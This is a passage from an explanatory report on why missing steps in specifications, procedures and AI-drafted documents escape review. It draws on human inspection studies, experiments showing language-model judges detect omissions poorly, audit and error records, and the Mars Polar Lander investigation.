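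Mund and colleagues had also briefed about half of the students immediately beforehand. They explained the purpose of the system and the business process from the viewpoint of a long-serving employee, and described the correct behaviour for both planted errors. The students could then ask questions. None of the briefed students caught the missing approval either. They had heard about the approval a few minutes earlier, but nothing in the text prompted them to use that knowledge.

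Only about 20 people read the altered text, so the true detection rate could still be around 15% even though none of them noticed the omission. Mund and colleagues add that the students' tests were generally rather poor, and that a briefing cannot replace years of working with a system. An experienced case handler would presumably notice that the approval was missing.

The experiment also removed a safeguard that people have at work, since the students could not ask questions while writing the tests. Some tried anyway, particularly those working on the use case with the planted errors, and one wrote that she would have liked to ask the customer questions.

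Testers can also introduce gaps themselves. Mund and colleagues reworded five correct requirements as negative statements, so that "the user must enter at least one character" became a ban on entering none. Students left 51% of the negative versions untested, compared with 38% of the positive ones. The difference may be due to chance (p = 0.15), but even with the positive wording, students left more than a third of these clearly written requirements untested.

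A survey in the same paper suggests that this also matters outside the classroom. At a large multinational company, 31 people who had helped to specify a system described their most recent project. Only 15 said that the specification contained all the requirements the team had identified. In four projects it contained half of them or fewer. So some requirements go missing even though somebody on the project knows about them. Colleagues who had taken no part in the specification relied on the document most, although they were the least able to tell what it lacked. Among those who used one, three quarters ranked it as their most informative source.

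### Physicians correcting drafted replies

In one study of professionals, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, meaning statements that were plainly wrong. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit a draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether their edits removed the error.

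The physicians did not do worse on the omissions, which suggests that missing content is not harder to notice in every setting. One likely reason is that they had the patient's message in front of them and could check the reply against each point it raised. The selected OWASP items served roughly the same purpose for the students in Rio. The readers of the pruned fault trees had nothing similar to check against, and neither did the Munich students while they were writing their tests.

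Physicians also answer such messages as part of their job. A physician who reads the patient's message before the draft may already have an answer in mind that does not depend on what the draft includes. Most reviewers of safety procedures are in a weaker position, because they read the finished text first and may never have done the job it describes.

The study is too small to establish that the two kinds of error are equally easy to catch. Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts give 80 chances to catch an error. Even if half of those involved omissions, a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The result also depends heavily on which four errors the researchers chose, since one conspicuous omission would raise the detection rate for omissions as a whole. The two rates could also be similar because both are low, since a physician who skims a fluent draft will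 miss false statements as well as omissions.

Another drawback of planted errors is that the researchers decide what a typical omission looks like. Biro et al. (2025) avoided this in a separate study of two commercial AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. A researcher played the patient and a medical resident played the physician, both reading from a script. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes, and two reviewers sorted each reported error into omissions, additions, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Because the products made these errors and nobody planted them, the reports alone don't reveal how many omissions the residents missed.

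## Experiments on language models looking for omissions

Language models now review documents, mark answers and read test transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) in far larger quantities than people could. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,568 model judgements of medical notes in a single experiment. A physician on the team judged 70 items in 58 minutes, and would have needed about 200 hours to judge 14,568 at that pace. If an organisation uses one model for all its reviews, every review has that model's weaknesses, so it matters whether models notice when something is missing.

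### Lines deleted from a text

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, set a very simple version of the task. They gave a model a complete text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests, which are proposed changes to computer code. A short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line. Yet the best of the 14 models scored 71%, and most scored below 50%. (The score, called F1, combines the share of missing lines that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.)

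Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models. They inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests and asked the models to find the additions. The models scored over 99% on the poems and between 86% and 97% on the pull requests. They scored 56.9 percentage points lower on average when looking for omissions in the same two kinds of text.

The proposed explanation is that these models use a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter for the next word of the answer, and a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out. To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker such as "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Scores rose by an average of 35.7% of their starting value, which took the mean from about 48 to about 63. This result fits the explanation but isn't very strong evidence for it, because a marker shows where to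 look and would help a human reader too. One model still scored only 52 with the better of the two markers, so the lack of anything to attend to can't be the whole problem.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for using them to check procedures, where only one step may be missing.

These scores belong to models from early 2025, which developers have since replaced. Two studies from August 2026 found the same imbalance on other tasks. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that graders use, and asked models to review them. The models caught answers that didn't belong six to seven times as often as missing ones, although the ratio was smaller for the largest model. Chen and colleagues point out that a reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but has to redo the author's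 work to find a missing one. Most of their models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the ratio may not hold for stronger ones. Fox and colleagues used newer models and a more realistic task, and examined what might help in much more depth.

### Judges of medical notes

AI scribes make more errors of omission than of any other kind. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The usual automatic check is a "judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges can detect omissions. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the main method they recommend. They have published the prompts, the test notes and the judgements, so others can check the results.

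Fox and colleagues could not use clinicians' notes as the answer key, because all 98 notes they compared with the transcripts had at least one material discrepancy. The two collections averaged 7.1 and 10.7 discrepancies per note. To build their own key, the researchers had a model extract the facts from each transcript, used further model calls to audit the list, and then corrected the note against it. To check the extraction, they ran it on consultations for which people had already written down the facts, and it recovered 646 of 650.

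Fox and colleagues then made pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it had an added or altered one. Deleting a fact was difficult because medical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the checks. They therefore also made pairs in which a fragment or full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

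Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of the judge, one for each combination of three choices: whether to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether to ask once or combine eight answers. They measured how often each version rated the flawed note below the correct one, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

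Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in real use, where a judge has to decide whether to flag a single note and there is no correct version for comparison. The best of the versions that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the yes-or-no versions flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32% of the complete ones, so people would soon start ignoring its flags.

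The imbalance seems to be specific to models more than to reviewing in general, since the physicians in the previous section caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors, though on a different task. The imbalance also depends somewhat on the model. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model from Google, omissions were again much harder to detect than additions, but with one design the model flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%.

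### Remedies that failed

Telling the judge to check completeness, asking it for a score and combining eight answers each slightly improved the result in the paired comparison. Together they raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but no version could pick out individual notes with omissions.

Changing the wording of the instructions helped slightly more. The judge Composo uses in its own work had an instruction saying omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16% to 26%. False alarms did not increase, though the judge was already flagging 12% of complete notes.

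Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In their main trial, one of the resulting prompts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. If they had tested it only on the first set, they would have wrongly reported an improvement.

An earlier run of the optimiser had produced a more useful winning prompt, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. It did poorly at first because the test settings gave the judge no room to reason and strictly limited the length of its answer, so the judge could not carry out the instruction. Without those limits, the same prompt became the best detector in the study.

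### Listing the facts and checking each one

The question "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look up. A presence check does, because it names the item. The students in Rio who had a few relevant security requirements to check did far better than those with a long general list, and a similar change helps models. Fox and colleagues' own version, which they call a pipeline, works like this:

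1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model call removes weak and duplicate facts and grades how serious the loss of each remaining fact would be.
3. A model decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The optimiser's prompt has one model do the listing and checking in a single call and give a score. Any score below 10 counts as a flag.

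| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge that gave a score for the whole note | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best yes-or-no judge | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Pipeline with separate presence checks | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods are an improvement, but they still miss most of the omissions. They do better on facts graded critical, where the single prompt flagged 59% of the notes and the pipeline 40%. The single prompt costs about 5 cents per note and the pipeline about 45, but the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it in seconds. The single prompt gives only a score, such as 9 out of 10, so the clinician has to reread the whole note.

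The list of facts explains only part of the gain. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, the paired result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79, so most of the improvement came from having to answer a closed question about every item. More reasoning raised the ordinary judge's result from 0.57 to 0.67, but it helped at least as much with added content, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not narrow.

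How the verdicts are combined also matters. One missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. On a subset of the notes, a threshold on that average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts with the same rate of false alarms. A safety review that reports its result as a percentage of items covered is likely to have the same problem.

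The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because an invented finding does not remove any of the facts on the list. A company that used it would need a second judge to check accuracy.

### The omission that defeats both methods

In 57 of the test notes, a fact was missing from the place where it belonged but was restated elsewhere. For example, the examination section might omit a finding that the assessment still refers to. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four, a rate no better than its false alarm rate.

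A note can still contain a fact but omit it from the section where a reader would look. In 55 of the 61 cases Fox and colleagues built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Similarly, suppose the introduction to the isolation sheet mentions that crews must prove every line dead, but the numbered steps don't include a test. A model asked whether the sheet mentions proving dead will answer yes, but a crew following the steps will still reach for the earthing leads before testing. A presence check for a procedure should therefore test whether the item is among the steps, and at the right point in the order.

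### How far the results carry over

The most serious objection to the study is that it may be circular. Fox and colleagues built the answer key by listing facts from transcripts, and the pipeline looks for omissions the same way, so it might just be good at finding the kind of omission they planted. They reply that a cruder method with different prompts did about as well in the paired comparison. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which, and the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. This evidence is weaker because the physician is one of the authors. No outside clinician has yet judged whether the planted omissions make the notes faulty, which Fox and colleagues call the main open question about validity.

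They also tried both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. Detection roughly doubled, but false alarms rose to 22% for the pipeline and 44% for the single prompt, because real notes leave out many things, not just one. Some of these false alarms may be genuine omissions that an earlier review missed. After the researchers reset its threshold on the real notes, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a verified omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In other uses too, a threshold chosen on tidy test documents will probably be wrong for real ones. The pipeline's flags were still informative. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it named the same fact that human-designed checks had verified as missing.

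### Students working with ChatGPT

Even if models miss omissions on their own, a person working with a model might do better than either alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software requirements, and the result suggests that help from a model can hurt.

Thirty-four computer engineering students in Florence inspected requirements for two simple video games, a week apart. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the first game and the other half for the second. Each document had about 40 requirements, roughly half of them defective. When students used ChatGPT, their detection scores were about 8% lower and they saved no time. Those who started with ChatGPT also improved less from one session to the next. Broccia and colleagues suspect that students left part of the work to ChatGPT and read less carefully themselves.

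The 95% intervals for the two conditions overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The students were beginners, and they used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in May 2025, which are far weaker than current models. More importantly for this report, the nine types of defect did not include missing requirements. They were defects visible in the text, such as vague pronouns, weak verbs and contradictory numbers. The experiment is a reason to have people inspect a document before they see a model's comments, but it does not show whether a chatbot would make them better or worse at finding a missing step.

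### When there is no source to list from

In the medical study, the transcript contained every fact that the researchers expected in the note. Some reviews of AI evaluations also compare a document with a source. A model can list the failed runs in test logs and check whether the report mentions each one, or list the requirements in published guidance and check whether an evaluation protocol includes them. But a step missing from the protocol may also be missing from the guidance, and then this comparison won't reveal it.

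*IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models on this harder task. It uses 660 specifications of research methods, each with one gap that would leave a programmer guessing how to build the method. The gaps were omissions, ambiguities and contradictions. They most often concerned the method itself, and next most often the evaluation, such as how to test the finished system. People had run into 163 of these gaps while trying to use or reproduce published work. Ma and colleagues made the other 497 by altering one detail in a complete specification. The models saw only the specification and had to say what was wrong with it.

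GPT-5.6-Sol, the best of 13 models, identified and correctly categorized 9.6% of the real gaps. On a sample of 50 cases, its result rose from 10% to 40% when it only had to identify the gap. People did substantially better on the same sample. The model also often misjudged the simpler question of whether a specification was ready to use, accepting 31% of those with a gap and rejecting 34% of those without one. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models may do better.

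In the next task, when Ma and colleagues told the model what the gap was, it wrote a question or instruction that would resolve it in 80.6% of cases, compared with 13.6% when it wasn't told. The model could resolve most of the gaps but failed because it did not detect them, much like the briefed students in Munich who had heard about the manual approval and still didn't notice it was missing.

One of the failures closely resembles the isolation sheet example. A specification described how a neural network should compute a set of scores and then normalise them, but left out a function that the network must apply to the scores in between. The model marked the specification as ready. The steps on either side of the gap were correct and read smoothly together, so nothing in the text suggested that a step was missing. Ma and colleagues found that models did better when a whole component was missing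 than when a single operation was missing from an otherwise detailed description.

In about two thirds of the real cases, the model named a different problem from the one the researchers had recorded. Most of these answers were probably misses, because human reviewers had confirmed nearly all the recorded gaps as the main obstacle to building the method. Some of the model's complaints may still have been fair, since few specifications cover every detail. This is also a practical problem for reviewers, because a model that always finds something to criticise looks thorough even when it misses the main gap.

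Testing the finished programs would not reliably have exposed these gaps either. In a small trial with 20 of the altered specifications, 45% of the programs a model wrote passed every test, but only 30% implemented the missing detail as intended.

A model without a source could try to write its own list of necessary steps from what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues found that models are better at judging items than at listing them completely, which suggests caution about this approach. In one test, the models saw 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in the main series scored 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time and 0.48 when it had to list all that fitted. Letting a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reason before answering almost eliminated the difference. However, the rule in that test determined exactly which words belonged. When the models had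 to write tests for computer programs from a description, without such a rule, reasoning helped one model but made no difference for GPT-5.1.

No short rule determines which steps a safety procedure needs. A model that checked procedures against the US rule on electrical work would flag a missing voltage test, but not the missing air test at the plant with the gas-filled pit. The model may well have learned that gas collects in pits, but it can use that fact only if someone mentions the pit in its input.

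## What error records and audit records show

The evidence on ordinary work comes from records kept for other reasons, such as reports of software errors to fix and audit findings to correct. Unlike in an experiment, nobody has an answer key to check these records against.

### Errors that surfaced only in use

In *Persistent Software Errors* (1981), Glass studied errors that nobody caught until the software was in service. Glass, who worked at Boeing, took the 100 most recent error reports from each of two military aircraft projects, whose programs had about 500,000 and 100,000 instructions. Programmers had filled in the reports by hand, and Glass read them one at a time, adding a new category whenever an error fitted none of the existing ones.

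The largest category, with 60 of the 200 errors, was "omitted logic", meaning that the program lacked code it should have had. Typically a programmer had changed a value and not reset it before another part of the program used it, or had written a condition that ignored relevant data. One of the reports lists the cause as "insufficient brain power applied during design". The category "requirements inadequate", for specifications too incomplete to define the solution, had 11 errors.

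Glass let an error count in more than one category, so these two figures may overlap. Together, the categories cover between 60 and 71 errors. In one report, the code ignored a connection between a validity check and an index. Glass explains that the error would have counted in both categories if the requirements had also failed to mention the connection.

According to the records, at most 11 of the 200 errors came from gaps in the requirements themselves, so treating the 60 as specification gaps would be a worse mistake. If a programmer forgot a branch that is in the requirements, a conformance check can find the omission.

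The true number is probably higher than 11. The report form had boxes for coding errors and design errors but none for faulty requirements. It also had a box for "software not in error", which a programmer could reasonably tick when the code followed an incomplete specification exactly. Glass excluded reports of problems that the software had not caused and of changes that users merely wanted, so he may have excluded some missing requirements too. Ten of the 11 errors came from one project and one from the other, which may reflect how the two teams filled in forms as much as the quality of their specifications.

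Requirements play a much larger part in Lutz's 1993 study of errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. The first cause includes wrong requirements as well as missing ones, but in both cases a programmer could follow the document and still produce a dangerous program.

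### Early records and late records

Neither study shows that omissions escape checking more often than other errors do. To show this, researchers would also have to classify the errors caught early in the same projects.

*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) describes an inspection at Brazil's national development bank. Reviewers spent 77 hours inspecting 35 use cases, written mostly by a contractor, before anyone built the software. They found 214 defects, of which the largest group was omissions, with 76, followed by incorrect facts, with 46. So reviewers can find many omissions in real documents.

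At least 42 of the 76 omissions they found were a missing user role, a missing link to a business rule, a missing form field or something similar. A use case normally has a place for each of these, so a reviewer can see when one is empty. Another 11 were missing business rules, which a reviewer has to know the bank's business to notice. When the team discussed why writers had left out details of business rules, they named the complexity of the field, lack of knowledge of it, and the lack of a completeness check.

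If omissions are harder to catch than wrong steps, records of errors found in review will understate the share of omissions, and records of errors found later will overstate it. Suppose that a set of procedures contains 100 wrong steps and 100 missing ones, so omissions make up 50% of the errors. If reviewers catch 80 of the wrong steps and 20 of the missing ones, omissions will make up 20% of the review record. Of the 100 errors that remain, 80 are omissions, so the later record will be 80% omissions if all of those errors come to light.

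The published figures don't show this pattern. Omissions make up about 36% of the bank's early record, and omitted logic makes up 30% of Glass's late one. But the bank's figures cover requirements and Glass's cover code, and the researchers classified defects differently, so the comparison isn't evidence that omissions are as easy to catch as other errors.

Some missing steps are never recorded. If half of the 80 missing steps in the example never cause visible trouble, the later record will contain 40 omissions and 20 wrong steps, and a reader cannot tell from it that another 40 steps are still missing. The gap in the eleven-step isolation sheet could have gone unrecorded for decades if the contractor had not added a second feed.

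### A missing limit at Nortel

At the Canadian telecommunications company Nortel, inspectors and testers both missed the same gap. Engineers spent 50 person-days inspecting an 80-page specification for software that lets administrators build telephone services. In *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, Wong and Chechik describe rewriting the specification as a formal model, a precise description of the states the software can be in and the events that move it from one to another. They reported 56 errors in the specification, most of them due to vagueness or missing information.

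One of the missing items was the maximum length of a password. A malicious caller could crash the system by entering an abnormally long one. Nortel's testers had officially finished testing the component without finding this flaw, because they had written their tests from the same specification. Wong and Chechik found 50 faults in the finished software, compared with 23 in Nortel's own testing, and traced 18 of the 50 to problems in the specification.

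Building the model made such gaps easier to see because the modellers had to decide what the software does with each digit a caller enters. Jaffe and Leveson have a similar rule that a specification must define a response to every possible input. But other factors may also have helped. Wong and Chechik spent about as long understanding the document and questioning the engineers as they did on the formal description, and those conversations could have exposed gaps by themselves. They also already knew the notation and had no deadline.

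Nortel did not count the errors its inspectors found, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from the 56. A one-day workshop gives slightly better evidence that modelling adds something to inspection. Six Nortel engineers inspected two short descriptions by hand and then modelled them. Modelling led them to many more errors, including some that the researchers had neither planted nor noticed. Part of that gain could have come from examining the descriptions a second time.

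### Emergency procedures at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its inspections from checking compliance to checking whether procedures would work. After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear plants had to rewrite their emergency operating procedures, which guide operators when something goes wrong with the reactor. Each plant sent the NRC a plan for writing them. At first the NRC mainly examined how well plants were following these plans. In early 1988 it suspended those inspections and began examining whether the procedures themselves were technically adequate and usable, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*.

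For the new inspections, teams had to establish that the procedures were technically correct, that operators could use them effectively, and that operators could carry out the actions with the plant's equipment, controls and instruments. The last point is hard to check just by reading the procedure, because an instruction to read a gauge may look fine on paper even if the plant has no such gauge.

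The teams inspected 28 plants, and follow-up inspections continued until September 1991. By then the NRC had published its lessons from the first round, and some plants had dealt with them. At most of the plants in the next phase, however, inspectors still found technical problems, according to the NRC (1992). The errors included:

- incorrect, unnecessary or incomplete steps;
- actions that called for instruments the plant lacked;
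- equipment that operators could not reach, or that nobody had put in place;
- actions that the conditions of the emergency itself would make impossible;
- too little guidance for some critical actions, such as overriding an interlock.

Several of these are specification gaps in which a condition is missing. The procedure gives the right action but omits what must be true before anyone can perform it, or the step that would make it true. An inspector who only compared the procedure with the plant's writing plan could easily have approved such a step.

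Many plants also had inadequate verification and validation, which the NRC lists among the causes of these errors. The findings are good evidence that a procedure can go through a plant's approval process and still be impossible to follow, but they do not show that more thorough validation would have missed the same errors. The NRC also groups incomplete steps with incorrect and unnecessary ones and does not say how many there were of each.

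Not every deficiency made a procedure unsafe to use. At the Crystal River plant in Florida, a team found many technical and human factors deficiencies, but the NRC (1988) judged the procedures adequate for continued operation while the plant's owner improved them further.

### What auditors ask people to correct

Audits usually produce a list of corrective actions. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *Audit masquerade*, studied 327 such actions to see what auditors wanted changed. In an interview about the work, *Do audits improve the safety of work*, Hutchinson discusses how weakly audits are connected to improvements in physical safety and warns that audits can "fail silently". An organisation completes the actions and feels reassured, while a serious hazard remains that the auditors never examined.

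A list of corrective actions is indirect evidence for this, because it leaves out the hazards that auditors missed. Sites with few physical dangers would also produce lists full of paperwork fixes. Examining the same sites independently would help distinguish the two explanations by showing which hazards the auditors had missed.

Bjelle and Sydnes found in *Auditing Industrial Safety Management* that the companies in their case study managed safety largely through workers' experience and wrote little down, while the auditors concentrated on formal documents and on evidence from higher levels of management. In such a company, an auditor could study a plant's documents at length without learning that one electrician always tests the line.

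According to Wassenaar (2024), in *Twice as likely to die*, Hutchinson and colleagues want auditors to compare the documents with what they see and hear from workers, and to correct the discrepancies. This comparison could reveal the electrician's habit, but a step that is neither written down nor performed would produce no discrepancy.

Many corrections also assume that the written procedure is right. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding safety engineering practice*, give the example of introducing a checklist so that people follow the steps, which will not solve the problem if the procedure itself is wrong. They add that nobody has enough data to say how often this is the case.

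A follow-up audit can have the same limitation as the original audit if it checks only whether corrections were carried out. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003) checked whether managers had made planned corrections on schedule, but did not determine whether the corrections had solved the problems. The plant in the isolation example could pass an audit like that by holding a refresher course on the eleven steps. *Findings and prompt action for non-compliance*, from New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, examined the corrections themselves, which aviation auditors had asked for, and found that some did not address the root cause.

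The worst results for internal audits come from the Union of Concerned Scientists (1998), an American advocacy group that monitored several nuclear plants. In one year, the plants' internal auditors found none of the more than 200 problems that workers, NRC inspectors and equipment failures revealed. The group attributed 44% of the problems to poor procedures and 35% to workers' mistakes.

If the problems were independent of one another, finding none out of 200 would mean, with 95% confidence, that internal auditors found less than about 1.5% of the problems that entered such reports. That is a very poor result for people whose job includes finding problems. They may have found more than this suggests, since plants may have corrected some of their findings without reporting them in the same way. The label "poor procedures" can also cover confusing or outdated instructions as well as missing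 steps.

### The case for conformance audits

An audit that cannot find a missing step may still be useful, because people also skip steps that are in the procedure. Inspectors at the Prairie Island nuclear plant found that nobody had carried out the planned periodic audits of the emergency procedures between April 1984 and April 1988, and the NRC (1988) recorded this as a violation. Finding it required only comparing a schedule with a set of records.

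Auditors in the chemical industry often find similar lapses. Some sites have no evidence of the yearly inspection that OSHA requires for isolation procedures, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. The inspector is supposed to check whether the procedure gives the necessary protection, so simply checking for the inspection certificate can lead to a specification review that would otherwise not take place.

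Chemical Processing also describes audits that find real gaps in procedures. OSHA requires instructions for seven phases of operation, and auditors who compare a site's manual with that list often find no procedure for starting up after an emergency shutdown. The site may have a good procedure for a normal start, but an emergency shutdown usually leaves the equipment in a different state, and operators first have to bring it back to the point where the normal procedure can begin. The people who wrote the manual had either not thought of this or assumed the normal procedure was enough. The auditors found the omission because their criteria came from outside the site.

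Practitioners disagree about how much more to expect from audits. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* reports a survey in which a sizeable majority thought audits offered more than a site's own assessment with outside support, reasoning that auditors uncover major hazards the site was unaware of. Given a scenario in which a major accident followed an audit, only about 30% agreed that the audit had failed. These are opinions from people who may have had a professional interest in audits, and the survey did not count the hazards auditors had uncovered.

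Some practitioners think the criticism misunderstands the purpose of an audit. When Bateman, of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, asked readers about Hutchinson's findings, one replied that audits provide assurance and that the people who know a process best should look for early warnings. Another wrote that an audit never establishes that an organisation is safe. MITRE's *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (2021) calls auditing necessary for checking compliance with minimum criteria, but recommends separate evaluations to find out whether a safety programme is reducing risks.

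This defence is reasonable if everyone who relies on an audit understands it the same way, but it doesn't help a director who takes "full compliance" to mean that the electricians are safe.

Audits may also prevent failures that never appear in their findings. Suppose that crews with the full twelve-step procedure would skip the voltage test on 50 of every 1,000 jobs if they expected no audit, but skip it on only five when they expect one. An auditor who observes a random 100 of those 1,000 jobs will see an average of 0.5 skipped tests, and often none. The audits then look pointless, although they prevent 45 dangerous omissions per 1,000 jobs, because crews who were careful without audits would produce much the same record.

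Accident rates are too coarse a measure to distinguish between these possibilities. Wassenaar reports that New Zealanders are about twice as likely as Australians to die at work, even though New Zealand law requires company officers to verify their organisation's safety, which they often do through audits. But New Zealand based that law partly on Australia's, so the duty is unlikely to explain the difference. New Zealand's own rate fell from about 24 deaths per million people of working age in 2016 to about 18 in 2022, and audits may or may not have contributed. A better test would be to introduce audits at some randomly chosen sites before others. Independent observers at all the sites would count both the written steps that crews skip and the necessary steps that the procedures lack.

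## Accidents in which a missing step had passed review

Investigators of a single accident can sometimes learn how a missing step got past its reviewers, because they can read the drafts, minutes and test records. Accident rates don't provide this information. The inquiries into the loss of a Mars lander, an oil rig and a military aircraft each found serious faults in a document that people had already reviewed or approved.

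### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The lander was supposed to unfold its three legs at about 1,500 metres while still on its parachute, then drop free and brake with rocket engines. A magnetic sensor in each leg would signal touchdown. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of that signal, or the lander might tip over.

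Engineers knew that the sensors usually gave a brief false signal when the legs sprang open. The software therefore needed to disregard anything the sensors had reported before the last few metres of the descent. The system requirements, which covered the whole spacecraft, stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres.

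The software requirements, from which the programmers worked, lacked the condition. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, found that engineers had carried over all the other touchdown requirements but left this one out (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000). The programmers did prevent the software from cutting the engines above 40 metres. But if a leg's sensor showed touchdown on two readings in a row at any time after the legs opened, the software stored "touched down" for that leg and never erased it. At 40 metres, the software would act on the stored value and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

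At 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors, but the check used only current readings. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed and the software used the stored value.

Copying the sentence across might not have been enough. A programmer could read "use" of the data as shutting down the engines, which the software already waited until 40 metres to do. The sentence also didn't mention the false signals, so a reader could not tell its purpose. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software could withstand such signals.

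Engineers at the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, had reviewed the software's requirements, design, code and test plan in a series of walkthroughs. These meetings were well attended, and people took minutes and closed the action items. But the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent, and the others did not know about the false signals, which a test of the legs had revealed on 16 June 1997, two weeks before the code walkthrough. JPL nevertheless judged that the meetings had "the proper attendance", which suggests that the walkthrough procedure was also missing a step, because it did not require the sensor engineer to attend.

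The programmers wrote their tests from the software requirements, so no test covered the missing condition. They did test a sensor stuck in the on position, and the software handled it correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design.

On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs of the assembled lander with the touchdown software running. This test could have exposed the flaw, but an error in a wiring drawing kept the sensor signals from getting through. Technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads and nothing registered. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the touchdown signal confirmed that the repair had worked. But they did not unfold the legs again, so they did not test how the software responded to the legs opening.

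Another check came even closer to catching the problem. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the landing could fail. Their fault tree included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described how the software worked and how its engineers had tested it, and the experts wrongly concluded that the hazard had been dealt with.

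The flaw came to light by accident during testing of the lander for a 2001 mission. An engineer pressed a button that simulated touchdown, realised it was too early and let go, but the engines still shut down prematurely. The 2001 team fixed the software by adding one line that resets the stored value before each new pair of readings.

Comparing the two sets of requirements sentence by sentence would have been the easiest way to find the omission earlier. A reviewer could also have asked what the software does with an input that arrives when it shouldn't, a question from Lutz's plain-English version of the Jaffe and Leveson criteria. That question leads more directly to the flaw because it does not depend on how a programmer reads the word "use".

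Repeating the leg test would probably have revealed the problem too. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a signal after two positive readings in a row. It would always accept a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more and never one shorter than 10. In between, it would accept a signal lasting d milliseconds with probability (d − 10)/10, which is 60% for a signal of 16 milliseconds. When engineers later unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in Mars-like conditions, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, and either would have led to an early shutdown. To notice the problem in 1998, engineers would still have had to look at the stored values or run the software through to the 40-metre point. JPL's board says only that a repeat "might have" detected it.

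The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain that this flaw destroyed it. JPL's board called the flaw the most probable cause but listed six other plausible ones, including a slope too steep to land on. The evidence that the software had the flaw is much stronger than the evidence that the flaw destroyed the lander.

### Deepwater Horizon

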